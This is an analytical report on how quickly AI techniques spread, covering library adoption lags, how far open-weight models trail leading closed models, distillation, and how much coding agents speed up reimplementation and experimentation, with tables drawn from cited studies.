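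Even this would not show an agent implementing a new method within days of publication. Claude Opus 4.6, which was available that spring, could have been trained on the TurboQuant paper, since Kohler and colleagues date the end of its training data to four months after the paper appeared.

The ICML contest produced dated records of far more agents, but few of its participants were trying to put a method into software for others to use. The documented cases are therefore too few to show how much agents have shortened the time to a first working version outside the laboratory.

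### Methods in the research literature

Studies of the literature can follow many more techniques than a table of five, though they measure something different. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, collected 122,446 papers from AI journals and conferences published from 2005 to 2019. They trained a model to find the names of methods, datasets and performance measures in the text. They took the reference that papers cited most often beside a method's name as the method's origin. This gave them 5,118 methods and 4,105 original papers. In a manual check of 800 methods, the software had found the right paper for more than 90%.

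Yao and colleagues also found that researchers applied methods to new datasets increasingly quickly over the period. Methods from China gained influence in other countries, they found, while the influence of French methods declined.

The acceleration happened before language models could write useful research code, so agents can't have caused it. Free software libraries and preprints are plausible causes. The growth of the field may also explain some of it, because when more papers are published each year, a method will be used on more datasets. A method can also appear in hundreds of papers without entering any product, or run in a product that no paper mentions.

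Language models have also spread faster among researchers over time. Trišović studied 62 models and more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and found that the time a model took to reach peak use among scientists fell by 27% with each successive release year (cited in Gabashvili, 2026, *When Technology Outruns Science*).

### Academic tests of year-old models

Research literature also lags behind AI products. Gabashvili examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested language models, many of them on medical questions. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the publication date.

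| Year | Median age of the newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The 2023 figure was bound to be low because ChatGPT had only come out in November 2022. The median has since stayed at roughly a year and a half, but developers now release models more often, so more of the models studied have a successor by the time a study appears.

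Peer review accounts for the smaller part of the delay. Among the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model in each article was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. The newest model in preprints, which don't go through a journal, was still a median of 218 days old.

This is informative about technique lag, because a researcher can start using a new commercial model on the day of its release by changing a line of code, without reimplementing anything. The months before submission must go to other work, such as designing the study, collecting data, grading answers and writing, or the researcher chose an older model from the start. Gabashvili can't separate these causes, since papers rarely say when the work began.

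In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and compared each paper's best model with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Part of the gap comes from researchers testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available.

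The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the tests were run. Just 18% of the papers whose full text they examined gave a date. The gap was only 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. The researchers who gave dates may have been more careful, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models in the other papers look further behind than they were.

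Someone who relies on journal articles to learn what AI can do will usually read about models that developers have since replaced. This also applies to studies of paper reproduction.

### Failed techniques and secret uses

LoRA, FlashAttention, speculative decoding, DPO and GRPO are in the table because they succeeded. Most published methods never reach a common library, so they have no adoption lag to measure. This survivorship bias makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is.

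Suppose researchers publish ten methods in the same month. Three reach a library, after 2, 5 and 11 months, and the other seven have not reached one after three years. The average lag of the three successful methods is 6 months, but the median for all ten is more than 36 months. The average is useful to someone who already knows that a method will catch on, and the median to someone reading a new paper who doesn't know whether it will. Even Yao and colleagues, whose study covers thousands of methods, counted only those that other papers had explicitly cited more than once.

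The lags recorded for recent techniques are also biased toward short ones. In early December, a method published in June 2026 has a known lag only if it reached a library in under six months, and slower ones will enter the record later. A list of recent successes would therefore show shorter lags than a list from 2021 even if nothing had changed, and coding agents could easily get credit for the difference. A fairer comparison would take every method published in a given month, including those that haven't reached a library, and measure the share that had reached one a year later. TurboQuant can't support a claim of faster spread for the same reason, since people wrote about it because outsiders had built it so quickly.

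Secrecy, by contrast, makes some lags look longer than they were. A company can adopt a method within weeks of reading the paper and mention it only years later, or never. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had trained the model. FlashAttention had been public for almost ten months by then, but outsiders could not tell from the report whether OpenAI had used it.

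## How long do a leading laboratory's advances take to reach rivals?

Rivals have taken from a few weeks to two years to match a leading laboratory's advance. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's main measure, but six or seven months behind on other tests.

A developer can start using a method from a software library in an afternoon, but to catch up with a leading laboratory, a rival has to train a model that performs as well. That usually takes many methods, some of them unpublished, and a lot of computing power.

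### GPT-3: 7 months or 23

DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 with Gopher within seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, took 23 months. Meta shared the weights with researchers who applied for them, and Cottier estimates in the Rethink Priorities study that hundreds to thousands of people could get access.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. They built their own after OpenAI demonstrated both. Smaller groups could read the GPT-3 paper but couldn't afford to build a similar model. Cottier is 85% confident that for two years every publicly known model of this class came from an AI company with more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body.

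By the time Meta copied GPT-3, the job had become much cheaper:

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Some of these estimates are very rough, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3's total computing cost. Much of the fall in cost came from better hardware, since Meta's GPUs could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Published research and free software for training large models also made the engineering easier.

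Money could partly replace expertise. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing in 2022 could not have afforded failed runs, so it would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it would have needed only about four people, with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models.

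Published details saved some time and money. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's training settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. Copying a full set of published settings for such a model saves about 8% of the computing cost. A new idea saved more. In 2022 DeepMind published better rules for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on, and a developer who followed them could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computing power.

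Meta's project to copy GPT-3 took 78 days, including 33 for the final training run, and Meta published its paper four months after training ended. The project therefore began about 16 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Since those 16 months made up most of the 23-month gap between the two publications, faster programming could have removed only a small part of the delay.

### AlphaFold 2: close in seven months

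DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a contest to predict structures that other scientists have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, an academic team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, its attempt to match AlphaFold 2.

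According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 took in aligned sequences of related proteins, processed them with attention and produced a structure directly. They also knew that the part that built the structure was equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. They did not know the exact architecture, what the training rewarded and penalised, or DeepMind's other training innovations.

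RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On the contest's proteins, it averaged about 80 out of 100 on a measure of similarity to the true shape, while AlphaFold 2 averaged about 90. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 GPUs, which Ho estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's computing power.

No full description of the method existed, so the academics could not simply reimplement it. They had an outline and proof that the problem was solvable, and had to work out the rest themselves. A skilled group came close to the laboratory's result in about seven months.

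### Reasoning models: from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model that learns through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI described the approach only in general terms and hid most of the model's working from users. Other developers released reasoning models within months:

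| Model | Release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, close to the 75% scored by the full version of o1. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full version, which was released in early December.

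DeepSeek also seems to have used much less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Ho also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated.

The gap between two laboratories' releases can be much longer than the time the second one needed to work out the method. Ho reports hearing that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1, although it took more than five months to release one. The claim is second-hand, but Ho finds it plausible. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so even if the claim is right, Anthropic was probably more than two weeks behind.

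DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, which used GRPO, but not its training data or code. Small teams began to rebuild parts of it almost at once:

- **TinyZero.** Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced a small version of the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained without first showing it worked examples. They used a model with 3 billion parameters and two tasks: multiplication, and a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check its answers and try alternatives. They put the cost at under $30.
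- **s1.** A team from Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took less than half an hour on 16 H100 GPUs, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. The model scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. The team did not reproduce R1's reinforcement learning, because it used distillation instead.
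- **Open-R1.** Hugging Face set out to rebuild the whole of R1's training, including the missing data and code. By May 2025 it had matched the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. To do this it trained on about 350,000 examples of reasoning that R1 had generated. It had not reproduced R1 itself.

These projects were cheap because each started from a model that another company had paid to train. TinyZero is good evidence that outsiders could get the central technique working within days of DeepSeek describing it. But a model that plays one number game well is far less capable than R1, so small teams lagged much longer in capability than in technique.

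### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The three cases are famous successes, so they may not be typical. Comparing open-weight with closed models gives a more systematic measure, but it leaves out competition among closed developers, some of which are much closer to the lead.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch used the index to measure how many months apart the best open-weight models and the best models overall reached each score. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, because the scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as catching up after about 14 months.

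Epoch AI put the average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 at 3.5 months (about three in its headline), with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot over time. It closed in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and opened again that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

Using a slightly different method, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

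This test favors open models. To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in just 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The test can treat the two as level. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would be six months.

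Open models also scored 8 points lower on average, which suggests a gap longer than four months. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points represents about 7 months of progress (8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7).

The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the range it gave for the first.

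In August 2025, Epoch AI also found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after o1 scored 75%. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use may be longer.

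### One model, five estimates

A simpler method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The method doesn't account for uncertainty, so a one-point difference can change the result. The latest gap was 3.4 months. Over the whole record, gaps ranged from 2.2 months to the 9.8 months that DeepSeek-V3 took to match Claude 3 Opus.

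The 3.4-month figure is for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Two government bodies tested the model that summer: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
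|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Task length is one possible reason for the differences. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. One of its simulated attacks takes 32 steps on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there are few of them, and it can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack a skill or lose track of a long job.

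Public benchmarks can also overstate how well open models perform. Developers may tune a model for questions they can see, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. For example, on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, all three scored between 90% and 96%. Scores that high leave little room for differences, so tuning is not the only possible explanation for the smaller gap.

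Z.ai's own description of GLM-5.2 implies a much shorter gap. The company placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The gap in cybersecurity may also have widened since AISI measured it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on its own cybersecurity index. The tests differ, so this may not be a real change. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large improvements in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

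### Unreleased models and release delays

All these estimates compare models that people outside the laboratories that built them can test. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

Laboratories also differ in how long they wait to release a finished model. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, estimates that Z.ai takes days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this is probably the largest reason Chinese models stay so close to American ones, because Chinese developers can keep improving a model while the American companies are testing theirs.

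Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in August and releases it within days. The releases are about four months apart, but the Chinese laboratory reached that level seven months after the American one. Nobody outside the companies has the completion dates needed to correct for this difference with real models.

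### How rivals catch up without copying the method

A short capability lag does not show that the follower reproduced the leader's techniques. The follower may have trained on the leader's outputs, developed similar methods independently, hired people with the relevant expertise, or used more computing power.

Distillation is the most disputed of these. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges at least 10 million exchanges by MiniMax alone. At about 10,000 tokens each, Ho calculates, that would be 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples, to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models:

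| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger distilled models came close to R1, but the smallest lost most of its mathematical ability. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs for a broad range of abilities severalfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Leading laboratories can limit distillation by keeping their best models private, and a follower probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

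Lambert doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to the leading ones. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to much more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. Copying a rival's answers doesn't supply the practice tasks, the software to run them at scale or the knowledge of how to combine them. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this account, and Lambert can't see its training data. A lab can both distill and do a lot of reinforcement learning, so Lambert and Ho disagree mainly about how much each contributes.

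Lambert adds that American data companies are reportedly selling Chinese laboratories practice tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps including many of the same tasks that American laboratories use. If so, a rival can buy part of what made a leading model good without reading a paper or copying the model's answers.

Work that DeepSeek did independently of OpenAI probably explains part of its speed with R1. DeepSeek had published GRPO, a suitable training method, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI's announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to invest more in the method.

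Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Ho gives the example of people moving from OpenAI to Mistral. Others move to the leading laboratories, which can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

A follower with enough money can also catch up by using more computing power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 3 with about ten times as much computing power as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to estimates listed by Epoch AI. The two models came out within a week of each other in February 2025 and had similar scores on Epoch AI's index. xAI had therefore roughly caught up with Anthropic, but probably with less efficient methods.

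Several of these explanations usually apply at once, and the developers rarely disclose enough to separate them. A four-month gap between released models is therefore only weak evidence that techniques are copied quickly.

### Does copying make up for a tenfold compute deficit?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Ho argues that copying a leader's innovations can't make up for such a difference. To narrow the gap, copying has to help the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. If both become twice as efficient, the richer one still has ten times as much effective computing power.

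Leading laboratories can also adopt poorer rivals' ideas, because they read academic papers and study open models. Some innovations help richer laboratories more. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives larger efficiency gains as training runs grow.

Copying also takes time and computing power. Even a laboratory that learned exactly how a new model works on the day of its release would have to train its own, and if that took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. In practice, the follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which Ho takes as evidence that copying has not replaced most of their own research.

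Ho also cites an economics paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology was associated with a 2% to 3% rise in a firm's own market value. This is only a rough guide, because market value does not measure the ability to train a good model, but an effect of that size seems far too small to offset a tenfold difference in computing power.

An opposing factor is what Ho calls the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, which many people had doubted was possible, and others soon did the same. When a laboratory announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that the goal is achievable and can put people and money into it. They also avoid exploring approaches that don't work. GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 all seem to have had this effect, even though DeepMind and OpenAI initially withheld important details of the last two.

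Ho's argument is more convincing about overtaking the leader than about following closely behind. Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about one-eleventh of the computing power. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes the computing power used for experiments. But if they are roughly right, Moonshot compensated for most of a tenfold disadvantage in training compute within six months, through some combination of copying, distillation and its own research. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

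## How much time does an agent save, and how far does that shorten the whole lag?

In a small randomised trial, people with a coding agent reran published research about twice as fast as people working alone. How much a saving like this shortens the technique lag depends on how much of the lag was programming. Faster programming could remove most of the delay between noticing a method and using it if developers can add the method to an existing model, but it might remove a tenth of the delay or less if the method needs a new large training run.

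### How long the work took by hand

The best record of reimplementation before language models is Raff (2019), *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, which describes one person's attempts to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three quarters of its claims with the new code. The tolerances were generous. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup, 300-fold was close enough. By this standard, Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 64%.

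Clear writing was the strongest predictor of success. Raff implemented 45 of the papers after one reading, and reproduced all 45. The link between clarity and success is partly circular, because a paper that takes six readings is almost by definition hard to implement. Raff reproduced papers that specified their settings more often than average, and papers with many equations per page less often. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, despite having access to one.

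Help from authors also seems to have mattered a lot. Raff wrote to authors with questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. Raff presumably wrote mostly when stuck, so these papers were probably harder than the rest. Faster programming doesn't make authors reply sooner, although an agent can test many guesses at a missing detail in the meantime.

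Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, examined how long the same papers had taken to reproduce. Survival analysis estimates the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a successful reproduction, and can include cases where the event has not happened yet. Raff treated the 93 failures as papers that might still be reproduced with more work.

Start and finish dates are available for 90 of the 162 successful reproductions. The median time was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 days because some papers took months or years. The longest took four and a half years, on and off.

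These are calendar days, and Raff often put a paper aside to do other things, so the working time was shorter. But the figures leave out the papers he failed to reproduce. If the 90 papers are typical of the successes, Raff reproduced only about a third of all 255 papers within eight weeks of starting them (half of the 64% he eventually reproduced).

Raff was one person, working partly on old and well-known methods for a personal software library. A company that urgently wanted one method would probably have been faster. Still, judging by the record, writing the code could easily take weeks, which is a large share of the two months DPO took to reach a library but a small share of the twenty months LoRA took.

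### A randomised trial

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues measured how much time an agent saves. They chose one result from each of 20 papers, some of which were award-winning machine-learning papers and the rest social science papers. Five of the researchers each tried to reproduce the results of ten papers, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) and five without, assigned at random. Without the agent, they could search the web but not use generative AI. Each session was limited to three hours.

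The unaided sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with an agent. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the time limit without finishing, while all 25 sessions with an agent finished in time.

This ratio understates how much human work the agent saved. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person only had to start the machine and the agent, so one person could run several such jobs at once while doing other work. The participants found the agent most useful for installing software and running code, where it could usually solve the problems that came up. It at least partly resolved 112 of the 114 problems it met, while the people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved.

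The participants were also study authors and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how hard they worked. Nobody independently checked whether the results were right, so the trial provides evidence about speed but little about accuracy.

More importantly, the trial tested rerunning the authors' existing code, and each result needed less than 45 minutes of computing. The ratio of 2.11 is therefore a poor estimate of how much an agent speeds up reimplementation. It could be too low, because an agent can write hundreds of lines of code in minutes, or too high, because agents fail much more often without the authors' code.

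The twelve reproductions by Hans and Bilionis are more relevant to a developer. Their agent reimplemented each paper in 1.2 to 13 hours, compared with Raff's median of 53.5 days. But the agent's experiments were fairly small, and Raff's figure includes long interruptions, so dividing one by the other would greatly exaggerate the speedup.

### What an attempt costs

Small reproductions are cheap. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 on 396 runs, or $12.21 per run. Because most runs failed, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Only 13 of the 132 attempts without the authors' code succeeded, so if those attempts also averaged $12.21, each success cost about $124.

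GPU time made up 78% of the total cost, which limits the savings from cheaper language models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A 13-fold drop would cut the language model's share of a $12.21 run from about $2.69 to $0.21. If the GPU share stayed at $9.52, the run would still cost $9.73, a saving of 20%.

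With a more expensive model, the saving would be larger. But the main expense in reproducing a big result is the experiment itself. SAI's median cost of about $8,900 to fully reproduce an ICML talk paper suggests this. A developer can easily afford ten attempts at a small method, but testing it on a large model means paying for that model each time.

### The lag as a sum of stages

The technique lag for a method that ends up in a product can be written as a sum:

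total lag = t_notice + t_implement + t_experiment + t_train + t_release

Here t_notice is the time until a developer hears of the idea and decides to try it, and t_implement is the time to get working code. The developer then needs t_experiment to find out whether the method helps, t_train to train a full model with it, and t_release to test that model and give it to customers.

If an agent makes implementation s times as fast, that stage takes t_implement / s, so the total falls by

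t_implement × (1 − 1/s)

Doubling the speed saves half of the implementation time, and a tenfold increase saves 90%. Even instant programming can't save more than t_implement.

The table applies this to two invented cases. One changes how a finished model runs, for example by compressing its memory, and needs no training. The other changes pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. All the durations are assumptions, chosen so that the programming is equally hard in both cases.

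| Stage | Change to how a model runs | Change to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the idea | 2 days | 2 days |
| Implementing it | 20 days | 20 days |
| Running experiments | 2 days | 30 days |
| Training a full model | 0 days | 90 days |
| Releasing it | 4 days | 30 days |
| Total | 28 days | 172 days |
| Total if implementation is twice as fast | 18 days (36% less) | 162 days (6% less) |
| Total if implementation is ten times as fast | 10 days (64% less) | 154 days (10% less) |

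If the agent makes programming 10 times faster (s = 10), it saves 20 × (1 − 1/10) = 18 days in both cases. This removes most of the lag for the change to how a model runs, because programming was most of the work. For the change to pretraining, the developer still has to wait for the experiments, the three-month training run and the release, so even instant programming would only cut the lag from 172 days to 152.

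The saving also depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose the agent writes the code in two days, but an engineer then spends five days checking that it implements the method correctly. The stage takes seven days instead of two, so s is about 2.9 and the saving is 13 days. Agents are poor at judging their own success, so some checking is hard to avoid.

Checking is probably harder for the change to pretraining, so s may be smaller there. In RECLAIM, every agent's average score fell as the papers required more computing. Raff failed to reproduce any paper that needed a cluster, which suggests that people have the same difficulty.

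A laboratory that trains large models on a schedule would save time unevenly. Suppose it starts a major run every 180 days, and an agent gets a new method ready 18 days sooner. About one time in ten, the method will be ready for a run it would otherwise have missed, which saves 180 days. The other nine times, it will wait for the same run, and the agent will save nothing. The average saving is still 18 days, but a single case could make agents seem much more or less useful than they are.

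The result for the first case also depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the method, so faster implementation greatly shortens the lag only for a method that developers already want. TurboQuant was public for about eleven months before Google's blog post drew attention to it. If t_notice is 330 days instead of 2, the total lag is 356 days, and making implementation ten times as fast removes only 5% of it.

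### Do agents speed up the experiments too?

The calculation above changes only the implementation time. If agents also shorten the experiments, they save more time than it shows, especially for a change to pretraining.

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on this from inside a leading laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers its researchers' use of coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without human help:

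| Task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

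The rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise may not come from better agents. Researchers might learn to pick tasks that agents do well, which would raise the rate, or come to trust agents with harder tasks, which would lower it.

The 25% is a problem for the first worked example, because a company has to change this kind of code to use a new compression method. A first version that runs on one GPU is much easier to write than a change to the software that serves a large company's customers. So agents may shorten the time to the first outside implementation more than the time to a product.

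The 79% is useful during a long training run because an agent that notices a fault in the first hour can save days of computing. But it doesn't make the run itself faster, so a 90-day run in which nothing goes wrong still takes 90 days.

People are also still involved in much of the longer work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report, which found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one answer from a researcher can still save most of a day, so the share of tasks completed unaided understates the time saved. But if the question comes up at night, the agent may have to wait until morning.

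OpenAI's researchers seem to be running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to The Rundown AI. The researchers also had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. The question was hypothetical, and people are bad at estimating such things, but the answer implies a speedup far below tenfold for research as a whole.

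These researchers use agents heavily. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. Small teams could not afford this much use, so they may save less time than a leading laboratory.

### Choosing experiments more efficiently

An agent could also shorten the experimental stage by reaching the same answer with fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this separately from coding ability. The model under test proposes an experiment, a second agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. The model has one H100 GPU and up to 40 hours of computing.

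The eight tasks are open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. For comparison, 24 human experts worked on them under the same conditions, with the same coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt.

They report a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including the GPU, and $9,123 with a human expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

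The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months. So the models' speed at reaching a good result is improving much faster than their ability to find an excellent one.

In the pretraining example, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 30 days of experiments to 13. Together with tenfold faster implementation, this would shorten the total lag by 20%, from 172 days to 137, with a range of 131 to 150 days across the confidence interval. The combined saving is roughly double that from faster programming alone, but the training run and the release would still take 120 days.

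The real saving could well be smaller. TasteVal's tasks come with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate, but a laboratory testing a change to pretraining has to guess from small models how the change will affect a large one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5 lost half of its advantage in the same way, it would be only slightly more efficient than the experts, and the 30 days would shrink by about three or four days.

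The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Mistaking luck for an improvement does little harm in a test with one GPU, but a laboratory that then puts the useless method into a three-month training run could lose much more time than the agent saved.

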